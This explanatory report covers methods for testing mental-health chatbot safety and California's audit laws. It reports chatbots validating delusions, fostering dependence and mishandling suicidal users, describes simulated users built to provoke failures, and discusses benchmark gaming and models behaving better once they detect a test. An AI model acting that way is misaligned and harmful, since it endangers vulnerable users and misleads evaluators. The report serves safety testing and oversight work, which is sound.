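Nobody can ethically expose children to a possibly dangerous chatbot to see whether it harms them. Tests therefore measure what the chatbot says, and people then have to judge whether the replies are likely to cause harm. Testers have four main methods.

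| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Cheap, and identical for every chatbot | Misses what happens later in a conversation; developers can train on the questions |
| Human testers | Can change tactics and use the real app | Slow, expensive and hard to repeat |
| Simulated users | Can hold thousands of long conversations | May not behave like real people |
| Study of real conversations | Shows what users actually experience | Possible only after release; intrudes on privacy |

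Common Sense Media used human testers with teenage accounts on ChatGPT and found that parental alerts were not arriving. OpenAI and Anthropic use classifiers to study real conversations, but they can seldom tell from a transcript what happened to the user afterwards.

Most automated tests still ask a chatbot single questions and look for blatant failures, such as encouraging self-harm, according to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). Such tests can miss harm that builds up through misplaced kindness, such as reassuring an anxious person so often that they never face what they fear. Newer tests try to catch this with two extra language models. One, the simulated user, plays a person with a given vulnerability and aim. The other, the judge model, scores the chatbot's replies against a written scale.

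### SIM-VAIL, step by step

Weilnhammer and colleagues call their test SIM-VAIL. VAIL stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", a conversation in which replies that would help most people feed a particular user's illness. The test works as follows:

1. Three psychiatrists wrote profiles of users with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment.
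2. They combined each vulnerability with six intents. The user might want the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve or help with a risky action, offer reassurance, become someone to depend on, play down symptoms, or glorify distress. This made 30 profiles.
3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user. Its instructions were to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a safety failure, but never to ask directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime.
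4. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns, a turn being one message and one reply. It stopped early if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had already failed.
5. The researchers tested nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, and ran every combination three times. Five vulnerabilities, six intents, nine chatbots and three repetitions make 810 conversations.
6. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 dimensions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each turn separately. The analysis uses the 13 dimensions that concern mental health, such as validating harmful beliefs, inviting dependence and responding badly to self-harm. One of them, "concerning behavior", serves as an overall score.

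The chatbots gave the largest number of concerning replies to simulated users with psychosis or mania, and the fewest to those with OCD. Of the six user intents tested, they did worst when the user wanted to glorify an extreme state, depend on the chatbot or get help with something risky. Mentally healthy simulated users with the same intents got much safer replies, so the requests alone do not explain the concerning ones.

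Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. Part of this rise must come from the simulated user, which was trying to provoke a failure and could press harder with each message. To find out how much the chatbot contributed, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each of about 500 conversations with a safer one and let the conversations continue. The chatbot's later replies were then safer too, but only by an average of about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. The difference was still detectable five turns later.

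### Differences between models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02 for concerning behaviour on a scale from 1 (none) to 10. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 did worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, did best in a test where Anthropic models also played the user and the judge, so Weilnhammer and colleagues tested it again with OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose from 1.02 to 1.90, where higher is worse. They conclude that its lead was not due to the choice of tester, since 1.90 is still well below 3.02. This is probably right, although they don't report testing the other eight chatbots with GPT-5. The change also shows that an absolute score means little by itself, because the same chatbot looked almost perfect with one company's tester and visibly flawed with another's.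 A regulator with a pass mark of 1.5 would have passed it in the Anthropic test and failed it in the OpenAI one.

Averages can also hide rare failures. The judge that scored individual turns gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 7 or more in at least two of its 90 conversations, even though the average for whole conversations was close to the minimum.

All nine models are now out of date, so the ranking is no guide to which chatbot is safest today.

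### How well the judge agrees with doctors

The researchers recruited 27 doctors in Britain and the United States to rate 375 of the exchanges without knowing which chatbot had replied. The correlation between a doctor's rating and the judge model's was 0.49 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), compared with 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange.

The judge therefore predicted one doctor's opinion about as well as another doctor would have, which supports using it but is a low standard. With a correlation of 0.49, the judge's scores account for about a quarter of the variation in the doctors' ratings. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. Weilnhammer is a psychiatrist, and his scores for whole conversations matched the judge's more closely, but he had helped design the profiles. The judge's scores are good enough to compare averages over many conversations,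 but too noisy to determine whether a particular reply was dangerous.

The researchers work at University College London, Oxford, the University of Sydney, the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft AI. The senior author, Matthew Nour, is a Microsoft employee and shareholder, Weilnhammer is a paid consultant to the company, and Microsoft paid for the doctors' ratings. Microsoft sells a competing chatbot, Copilot, which was not among the nine tested. The AI Security Institute funded the simulations through a grant but did not run them. Nothing in the results suggests bias, and the team has released its code and data for others to check.

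### Companion apps in a crisis

SIM-VAIL tested no companion apps, but *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) tested two companion products and four general-purpose chatbots with the same conversations. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator, and one works for the research organisation FAR.AI.

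They wrote six personas, from teenagers to an elderly widow, and gave each two stages of crisis, suicidal thoughts without a plan (ideation) and with one (planning). An open-weight Google model, Gemma 3, played the user for 20 turns. The team tested Character.AI with three characters, which brought the number of chatbot set-ups to eight, and ran each combination of persona, stage and set-up ten times, for a total of 960 conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 checked the conversations for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, or "red flags", such as validating harmful beliefs, discouraging human contact and taking the place of professional care.

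| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more red flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps mostly got worse as the danger grew. Replika averaged 6 red flags per conversation at the ideation stage and 18 at the planning stage, while GPT-5.5's average fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Liao and colleagues describe the harm from companion apps as "crisis-agnostic", but Replika's threefold increase seems inconsistent with that description.

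Chatbots could recognise a crisis and still respond unsafely. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still produced five or more red flags in 82.5%. Companion apps often responded without judgement but referred users to crisis help far less often than general-purpose chatbots did. A crisis protocol that covers only detection would miss most of this harm.

There are reasons to be cautious about the exact percentages. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the red flags, but nobody checked whether GPT-5.4 applied them as a clinician would. Two of the six disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps at the planning stage. The team revised its definitions after the review. The judge, GPT-5.4, also came from the same company as GPT-5.5. Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended chat, so its results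 for the teenage personas show what might happen to a child who got past its age check.

None of this is likely to explain a gap between 77% and 17%. But the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, 20 conversations against 12, could easily be chance. The comparison can't show why companion apps did worse, since their models, instructions and training all differ from those of the general-purpose products. Even so, it is a good reason to test each character or persona an operator offers, and not just the underlying model.

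### Scenarios drawn from real cases

Psychiatrists' ideas about what might go wrong shaped SIM-VAIL's profiles. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), a study by an MIT team, started instead from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot seemed to have contributed to addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. The team used GPT-5 to extract the harmful pattern from each case and rewrite it for people of different ages, sexes and incomes, which produced 2,160 scenarios. In each scenario, the user's messages followed a clinical model of how the condition progresses.

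Four models answered every scenario, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply made harm more or less likely. Of the nearly 140,000 replies it classified, 53% improved the situation, 10% made no difference and 37% made it worse. Replies tended to be worse when the user was elderly.

Starting from real cases makes testers less likely to overlook a kind of failure that has already happened. But the 37% pools results from four quite different models in scenarios built around disasters, so it is not a failure rate for any product. The researchers also appear to have written the user's messages in advance, so the simulated person got steadily worse however well the chatbot replied. GPT-5-mini received each reply without the conversation before it, so it could have missed harm that depended on something said earlier.

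### Narrower tests

VERA-MH, developed mainly by the mental health company Spring Health, covers only suicide risk. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, in which a language model plays each of 100 personas in two conversations of up to 30 turns. Ten of the personas are not suicidal, to test whether the chatbot raises false alarms. The judge model answers up to 35 short questions, most of them yes-or-no, about whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and respected the limits of an AI. A bad rating therefore comes with a specific reason, which helps developers fix the fault.

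Short questions also seem to make judging more consistent. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians and a judge model rated 90 conversations from an earlier version. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. These figures are not directly comparable with SIM-VAIL's correlations, which are a different measure. All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the rating scale.

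The judge's mistakes are more worrying than its average agreement suggests. It missed 15% to 23% of the ratings where clinicians saw a high potential for harm, depending on which model did the judging. The test did reveal a common fault in the chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro). In half of the conversations, according to the judge, they failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or in danger. Common Sense Media found a similar fault in ChatGPT for Teens, which stopped asking users whether they were safe.

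Spiral-Bench, which the developer Sam Paech released in 2025, focuses on delusions and sycophancy. A language model plays a suggestible user over 20 turns, and judge models record how often the chatbot encourages delusional ideas and how often it pushes back. An operator needs both this kind of test and one like VERA-MH, which would miss a chatbot that responds well to suicide risk but tells a manic user that he has discovered new physics.

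### What a clean result proves

A chatbot that passes a test without a single failure may still have a true failure rate above zero, and the larger the test, the lower that rate is likely to be. If the chatbot fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result. For large *n*, this bound is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

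| Test | Conversations per chatbot | Upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL | 90 | 3.3% |
| Singapore crisis comparison | 120 | 2.5% |
| VERA-MH, suicidal personas only | 180 | 1.7% |
| MIT simulation | 2,160 | 0.14% |
| A test large enough to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even a low failure rate can mean many bad conversations when a chatbot has many users. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT. If each of them had one such conversation a week, and 1 in 10,000 of those conversations went badly, there would be 120 bad conversations every week.

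If the judge misses one failure in five, roughly as VERA-MH's judges did, the operator needs more conversations, about 37,500, to support the same claim.

Cost isn't the main obstacle to testing. Belli and colleagues put the cost of testing one company's chatbot over 200 conversations at around $220. At that rate, 30,000 conversations would cost about $33,000, which is trivial for a large operator.

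The conversations must also be independent, which is harder to achieve. Ten conversations with the same simulated user resemble one another, so they provide less information than conversations with ten different users. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of conversations by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of conversations per profile and ρ is the correlation between them. In SIM-VAIL, the correlation between repeated runs was 0.75. If failures in a single chatbot were equally correlated, its 90 conversations would be equivalent to only 36 independent ones, and a test with no failures would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 8%.

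Running a small set of profiles repeatedly therefore achieves little. If an operator ran 30 profiles 1,000 times each, even a correlation of 0.1 would make the 30,000 conversations worth only about 300 independent ones. The bound would be 1%, a hundred times weaker than the operator might claim. To do better, the operator would need thousands of different users, with different ages, illnesses and ways of talking.

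The bound also applies only to people like those in the test. For instance, SIM-VAIL's profiles don't specifically represent children, so a perfect score would be weak evidence for an assessment under Adam's Law.

### Whether simulated users behave like people

The doctors who rated SIM-VAIL judged 80% of its simulated users' messages to be broadly plausible or genuine, and only 1% clearly artificial. Spring Health's clinicians, who read whole conversations, were less convinced and gave the simulated users' way of communicating a middling 2.9 out of 5. The ratings may differ because messages that look natural individually can still form an unnatural conversation.

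Simulated users also don't reliably reveal as much or as little as they are told to. Bentley and colleagues instructed some to hint at suicidal thoughts and others to state them plainly, but the clinicians' ratings matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. In the mismatches, users were almost equally likely to seem more open than intended or more guarded. A test may therefore contain fewer guarded users than planned, which could make a chatbot look safer than it is, because hints are harder to catch.

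Simulation can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. SIM-VAIL's simulated users tried to make the chatbot fail, unlike most real users. Its scores are useful for finding weaknesses and comparing chatbots, but a regulator can't use them to estimate how often ordinary users receive harmful replies. That requires a sample of real conversations, which VERA-MH's judge can also score if an operator supplies them.

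None of these simulations covers the weeks or months over which people become dependent on a chatbot. SIM-VAIL's conversations end after ten turns, and VERA-MH treats each conversation as the user's first with the chatbot. Given how much memory increased sycophancy in the experiments by Bensal and colleagues, operators should run tests over several simulated days with memory switched on.

### Testing the product people use

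SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH test chatbots through the programming interface that companies sell to software developers. Testing this way is easier to automate than testing the consumer app, but it can leave out the app's system prompt, memory, crisis banners, parental alerts and the classifiers that block bad replies. The app might therefore be safer than the test results suggest, or less safe if its memory or personality settings make the model more agreeable.

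OpenAI relied on this difference when it defended releasing GPT-5.6 despite worse results on self-harm. An operator that makes this argument should test the finished app and publish the result. The Singapore team showed that outsiders can also test apps, by holding all its conversations through public interfaces. But a company can change its app without notice, so nobody may be able to repeat the test a month later.

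Operators should test the model both through the interface and in the app. If it does poorly through the interface but well in the app, the safeguards around the model account for the good result, and the model may be unsafe in products that other companies build on it.

### Training to the test

Publishing a test makes it easy to check, but also easy to game. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, so a developer can't memorise the answers, but its 100 personas are public and fixed. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a company could tune a model to these personas, or run the test repeatedly and report the best result. They point out that nobody can rule this out unless an independent party verifies which version and settings the company used.

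Adam's Law partly addresses the problem by making operators justify relying on public benchmarks alone. It would be more effective to require some tests with personas the developer has never seen, and to require operators to report every run. A company that ran a test twenty times would then have to disclose all twenty results, not just a clean one.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for this and found no case in which a chatbot recognised the audit. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Models released since then are also more likely to mention that they might be in a test. A conversation with no history, in which a stranger's symptoms escalate neatly over ten messages, contains many such signs.

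A model that detects signs of a test may respond more carefully than it would to a real user, so a pass is weaker evidence of safety, though a failure still counts in full. Operators can check for this by taking real conversations, with the users' consent and identifying details removed, and having the new model write the next reply. They can also compare failure rates before and after release. If real users who resemble the simulated ones get clearly worse replies, either the model is recognising the tests or the simulated users are unrealistic, and the operator should redo its risk assessment.

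## Carrying out an independent audit

An operator that assesses its own chatbot chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to record. Adam's Law adds an outside check called a child safety audit, in which an independent auditor examines the internal controls, processes and systems that the operator uses to comply with the law. Because this is a controls audit, the auditor has to check whether the required policies exist and whether staff follow them, but doesn't have to talk to the chatbot.

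The chaptered text of Adam's Law, the final version that the state filed on September 10, 2026, requires less than the earlier drafts that many online summaries describe. Those drafts required yearly audits and required that every full report go to the attorney general.

### Who needs an audit, and when

An operator must have its first audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first offers a companion chatbot to the public, whichever is later. The 2029 deadline therefore applies to ChatGPT and other products already on the market. A large company that launches its first chatbot in 2030 must have the audit before the launch, when the auditor can read the company's policies but can't yet see whether the company follows them.

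After the first audit, the operator needs another every two years. It also needs one before it releases a substantial modification, if its own risk assessment finds that the change increases the risk to children. This extra audit could catch a dangerous update before any child uses it. A setback like the one in GPT-5.6's self-harm tests might trigger one. But because operators assess the risk themselves, an operator that tests less thoroughly is less likely to find an increased risk and have to delay its release.

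Some operators escape the audit or can reduce the work:

- Those with gross revenue under $500 million in the previous calendar year are exempt until 2032. This probably covers many specialist companion apps, the kind of product that did worst in the Singapore crisis tests.
- Those that exclude children need no audit at all, so no independent party checks whether their age checks keep children out.
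- Those with several "comparable" chatbots can have one audit for the whole set. The law doesn't define the word, so an operator might try to group characters that behave very differently.
- Those that have had an audit under another law can reuse it if its scope was substantially similar.

### The two versions of section 21814

Adam's Law contains two versions of section 21814, its audit clause, because legislators were also considering AB 1405, a bill to regulate AI auditors. The first version applies only if AB 1405 did not become law. The second applies if it did and takes effect by January 1, 2027. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, the day before he signed Adam's Law. AB 1405 takes effect on January 1, 2027, so operators must follow the second version.

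The two versions have the same timetable, the same rules on access and the same summaries. The first also contains several protections that the second leaves out:

- The auditor must be external, competent and free from the operator's influence, and must follow professional auditing standards.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the operator may not make the fee depend on the result.
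- The report must list the audit staff, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they reviewed.
- The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury.

AB 1405 replaces most of these protections, but not the last. It requires a signed statement that the audit followed its rules, though not under penalty of perjury. The official digest at the top of Adam's Law still mentions perjury, so anyone who reads only the digest will wrongly think the penalty applies.

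### Choosing the auditor

The operator chooses and pays the auditor. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the final rules on whom the operator may choose. These rules apply to any audit of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law, a description that closely matches the child safety audit.

From January 1, 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts such an audit must register with California's Government Operations Agency. Applicants supply their contact details, any certifications, the laws they audit under, a description of their services and their standard operating procedure, including the auditing standards they apply. Registration doesn't require an exam, and the agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement, so operators can't treat it as proof of an auditor's skill.

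Registered auditors must then follow rules of conduct:

- They may not have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although they may accept reasonable payment for the audit.
- They may not evaluate a system or process that they designed or operated for the client.
- They may not assign anyone who worked for the client on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months.
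- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.
- The team must have the specialist knowledge the audit requires.
- They must keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, and may not punish employees who report violations.

The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the attorney general.

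The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) describes the original bill, which would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law is weaker and lets an auditor start work for the operator within days of signing the report. AB 1405 also doesn't explicitly ban success fees, though such a fee would probably count as an interest that impairs independence.

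The law has separate provisions for licensed accountants and their firms. It deems them to meet its rules on independence and most of its rules on reports if they follow their own professional standards, and their licensing board investigates complaints about them. The California Society of Certified Public Accountants had argued that this work already falls within its members' profession. Accountants know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, and they could lose their licences if they do the work badly. But a firm that normally audits payroll systems would need outside help to judge whether a protocol for suicidal teenagers is clinically sound.

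The two laws leave a gap in the first round of audits, which operators must complete by January 1, 2029, the day auditor registration becomes compulsory. An operator that finishes in 2028 can therefore use an unregistered auditor, who isn't bound by AB 1405's rules of conduct. The definition of a child safety audit still requires an "independent third-party auditor", but the detailed rules on independence were in the version of section 21814 that doesn't apply. Legislators could fix this by applying those rules to any audit completed before the register opens.

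The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned in 2025 that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' conduct and enough resources. AB 1405 addresses auditors' conduct, but it requires them to use widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and these may not exist. The committee's staff replied that demand for audits creates a supply of auditors, as a New York City law on hiring software had already led to several auditing firms. This example suggests that more auditors may appear, but checking hiring software for bias does little to prepare them to audit a crisis protocol.

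### What the auditor can see

The operator must give the auditor all documentation "reasonably necessary" for the audit, and must keep it while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterwards. The law doesn't mention interviews with staff, access to the model or test accounts.

The operator may impose security rules to protect cybersecurity, privacy, public safety, or trade secrets and other confidential business information. It can make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of material. Some limits are sensible, because the files may include children's messages about suicide. But a registered auditor must keep the evidence behind its results for ten years, which is difficult if it can't take copies. The operator and auditor should settle this before the audit starts, perhaps by agreeing that the operator will store a sealed copy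 that a regulator could inspect later.

### The report and its summaries

The auditor's report must state whether the operator has set up policies to comply with the law and followed them. Under the second version of section 21814, it must contain:

- a description of the policies and practices for each of the law's requirements
- the measures the operator took against risks to children, with documentation of the tests of how well those measures work
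- the internal controls for the rules on crisis response, default settings, chatbot behaviour, advertising and children's data
- any material departure from the law's requirements, with an explanation
- a detailed assessment of the internal controls, including whether the operator has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority

AB 1405 adds some useful reporting requirements for registered auditors. They must suggest fixes for deficiencies where appropriate, and disclose anything within the scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access they had.

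The report then goes to the operator, which has 30 business days to send a summary to the attorney general. The summary must cover the auditor's findings on the five items listed in Adam's Law. A responsible officer must confirm that it is accurate, though again not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days of receiving the report, the operator must also post a high-level summary on its website. An operator that received its report on December 31, 2028, would have until about mid-February 2029 to send the first summary and until March 31 to publish the second.

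The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", a phrase the law doesn't define. The operator then has another 30 business days to hand it over and may redact trade secrets and private information if it explains why. The report stays confidential, but the attorney general can use it to enforce the law. The attorney general may need the full report to discover that there is cause to ask for it, because even an accurate summary can mention a serious problem only briefly. Complaints from parents or tests by outside researchers could provide the cause instead.

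### How the audit clause changed

California legislators had tried to require audits before. The July 2025 version of SB 243 would have required operators to undergo regular independent audits and publish a summary of the results, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. Legislators removed the clause on September 4, along with other requirements, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025). Three days later, Tech Oversight California withdrew its support in a letter, *SB 243* (Haworth, 2025), that gave the loss of the audits as one of four reasons. The trade group TechNet later said that legislators had dropped the clause after industry showed them that it would be burdensome and might expose proprietary information.

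OpenAI and Common Sense Media revived the idea in early 2026 with the ballot measure they wrote together, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*. It would have required an annual audit, with the complete report sent to the attorney general. The attorney general would have written rules requiring auditors to have experience in child development as well as AI. Auditors would also have had to use controlled test accounts to test the chatbot's replies and try to provoke failures. OpenAI, which would have faced these audits itself, had therefore agreed to more testing than the Legislature later required.

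The measure also had weaknesses. Audits could not begin until the attorney general had written the rules for them, and the measure set no deadline for writing those rules. Its risk assessments covered only significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, so an auditor checking them could have ignored delusions and dependence unless they led to such an injury.

After the sponsors halted the measure, SB 1119 adopted much of its audit clause. In April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee described a draft with annual audits, full reports to the attorney general, a yearly public report and researcher access to anonymised data. The June 25 draft kept these features. Business groups told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that audits under European law were expensive and never-ending, and that the Legislature itself should define the purpose of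 audits. TechNet argued that outside audits don't necessarily make products safer than good internal testing does.

Legislators weakened the clause in two sets of amendments, which LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) dates to August 17 and August 28. The successive bill digests reproduced by CalMatters (2026) show that the first set removed the attorney general's yearly public report. The second, three days before the final vote, replaced automatic submission of the full report with the right to request it for cause. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla nevertheless announced that audit "findings" would go to the attorney general, which is true only of the operator's summary of them.

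| | Ballot measure | SB 1119, June 2026 draft | Adam's Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year | Every year | Every two years, and before riskier modifications |
| What the attorney general receives | Full report | Full report | Operator's summary; full report for cause |
| What the public receives | Summaries and a yearly industry report | Yearly report from the attorney general | Operator's summary |
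| Tests of the chatbot's replies | Required | Left to the attorney general's rules | Not required of the auditor |
| Access for researchers | Yes | Yes | No |

The final clause is better because it requires an audit before a riskier modification and lists the report's contents in the statute, so audits don't have to wait for regulations. The longer interval is also easier to defend because Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that wanted a stronger bill overall, had recommended audits every two years. The attorney general's loss of automatic access to the full reports is harder to justify. The reports would have stayed confidential anyway, and the attorney general could have used them to compare operators and notice when one auditor was consistently more lenient than the others.

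### Independent verification organisations

Newsom signed another law on auditing, SB 813, on the same day as AB 1405. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks, which a controls audit may not require, and in choosing the measurements to use. Companies, universities and non-profit groups can all qualify.

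An organization applying to become an IVO must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. An IVO may charge market rates to the companies it assesses, but its fee may not depend on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and any changes to its funding that affect its independence. The agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO over conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor security.

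No company has to hire an IVO, and an operator doesn't need one for its child safety audit. An IVO could still do that audit if it registered under AB 1405. It would then check whether the operator follows its crisis protocol, and its work as an IVO could also include measuring how often the chatbot mishandles a crisis.

The law gives companies little reason to volunteer for an audit. Under an early draft, courts hearing injury lawsuits would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit that follows one of the standards identified under SB 813 is relevant in court but doesn't settle the case. This is fairer to injured families, who would otherwise have had to rebut a presumption based on a certificate the developer had paid for. But it leaves companies with mainly reputational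 reasons to pay for an audit. Legislators also dropped a proposed state commission on AI standards, which some online summaries still describe as part of the law.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told CIO Dive that she sees the two laws as a first step towards a system where more audits are required or expected. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments but called California's laws a step in the right direction.

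### A worked audit of the crisis protocol

Suppose a company called Tern runs a general-purpose chatbot that many teenagers use. It had its first audit in late 2028 and hires a registered auditor for the second in late 2030. Among other requirements, the auditor must cover Tern's crisis protocol. When Tern determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it shows a button that connects the child directly to the 988 crisis line. The law allows this instead of notifying a parent.

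A careful auditor would want four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the auditor would ask for | What the law guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The protocol and its earlier versions, Tern's definition of "credible and imminent", the risk assessment and Tern's own test results | Access if reasonably necessary, possibly on site and without copies |
| Interviews | The engineer who sets the detector's threshold, the support staff and the executive in charge | No stated right |
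| Records | Logs of when the detector flagged a child and what the chatbot did next, plus samples of conversations | Probably the logs; access to conversations is unclear |
| Behavioural tests | Conversations through test accounts set up as teenagers' accounts, some linked to a parent's | No stated right; only documentation of tests already done |

The auditor starts with the documents. The protocol covers everything the law requires and names the executive responsible for it. The files also record that Tern raised the detector's threshold in March 2030, but not why.

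The engineer explains in an interview that the product team asked for fewer flags because users had complained about false alarms. Nobody retested the detector after the change, and the executive in charge learned of it a month later. The delay matters because the audit report must assess whether senior staff have real authority over the controls. Tern could have refused the interview, leaving the auditor with only the new number in a file and the executive's job title.

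The next step is to check the records. Over the year, Tern determined that 400 conversations showed a credible and imminent threat. According to the logs, the button appeared in 392 of them, or 98%. In the other eight, the child was using an old version of the app. On this evidence, Tern follows its protocol almost perfectly.

The auditor can't use the logs to find children whom the detector missed. The auditor could look for them in a random sample of conversations that the detector didn't flag, but such cases are rare. If one in 10,000 of these conversations contained a missed threat, someone would have to read about 30,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would also have to read thousands of private messages from children that have nothing to do with suicide. Tern has few preserved conversations to offer instead, because showing the button doesn't require it to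 keep the conversation.

The auditor therefore opens test accounts and runs 200 conversations written by clinicians, each containing what should count as a credible and imminent threat. The teenager states the danger plainly in half of them and reveals it through hints spread over a long exchange in the rest.

| | Plain statements | Hints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test conversations | 100 | 100 | 200 |
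| Detector recognises the threat | 95 | 25 | 120 |
| Button appears | 94 | 24 | 118 |

The button appears in 118 of the 200 conversations, or 59%. Both percentages are correct, because Tern nearly always acts once it has detected a threat, as the logs show, but often failed to detect one in the tests. The test conversations are harder than average, so 59% is not an estimate of how many real children get help. The result does show that the detector handles hints badly. Repeating the tests with the old threshold would show whether the March change caused this.

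A report that just meets the law's minimum would probably include only the first percentage. The auditor might list the eight failures as a material departure from the requirements. The 80 missed threats are harder to classify, because the duty to show the button begins only when Tern "determines" there is a threat. A good auditor would still describe them as a weakness in Tern's controls and recommend retesting the detector.

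If Tern had refused to cooperate with the interviews and tests, AB 1405 would require the auditor to disclose any material gaps that resulted. But the summary for the attorney general must cover only the five items in Adam's Law, and limits on the auditor's access are not among them. Tern could leave these limits out of the summary, and the attorney general would learn of them only if it found cause to request the full report.

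## Judging what independent audits can establish

In the invented audit of Tern's crisis protocol, the crisis button appeared in 98% of the cases Tern's detector flagged but in only 59% of the test conversations. Neither figure measures whether any child was safer. Auditors might try to answer any of three questions, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that could answer it | What a "yes" leaves open |
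|---|---|---|
| Do the required procedures exist, and do staff follow them? | Policies, interviews, logs | Whether the procedures work |
| Does the chatbot behave as required? | Test conversations, samples of real ones | Whether the replies help anyone |
| Are users better off? | Experiments, or studies that follow users over time | Whether the benefit will survive the next update |

Suppose 1,000 children in imminent danger write to Tern's chatbot and it responds as it did in the tests. The button appears for 590 of them. If one in ten of those children presses it, 59 reach a crisis line, and some of them would have called anyway. Tern could improve its detector until the button appeared for 950 children, but at the same rate only 95 would press it. An auditor testing the chatbot would rightly report a big improvement, although more than 900 of the children would still not have reached the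 crisis line.

Weak paperwork doesn't prove that a chatbot is dangerous, either. A small company with few written policies may have a careful product.

### What European auditors found

No chatbot operator has yet had an audit under Adam's Law, so the best evidence comes from similar laws. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. Under Article 37, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. For each legal duty, the auditor either gives an opinion (positive, positive with comments, or negative) or declines to reach a conclusion.

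Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). On average, the auditors judged that companies complied with more than 85% of the requirements (Tech Policy Press, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*).

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers some of the firm's own work, found that positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79% in the second year, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Yet 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, apparently because failing a few duties was enough.

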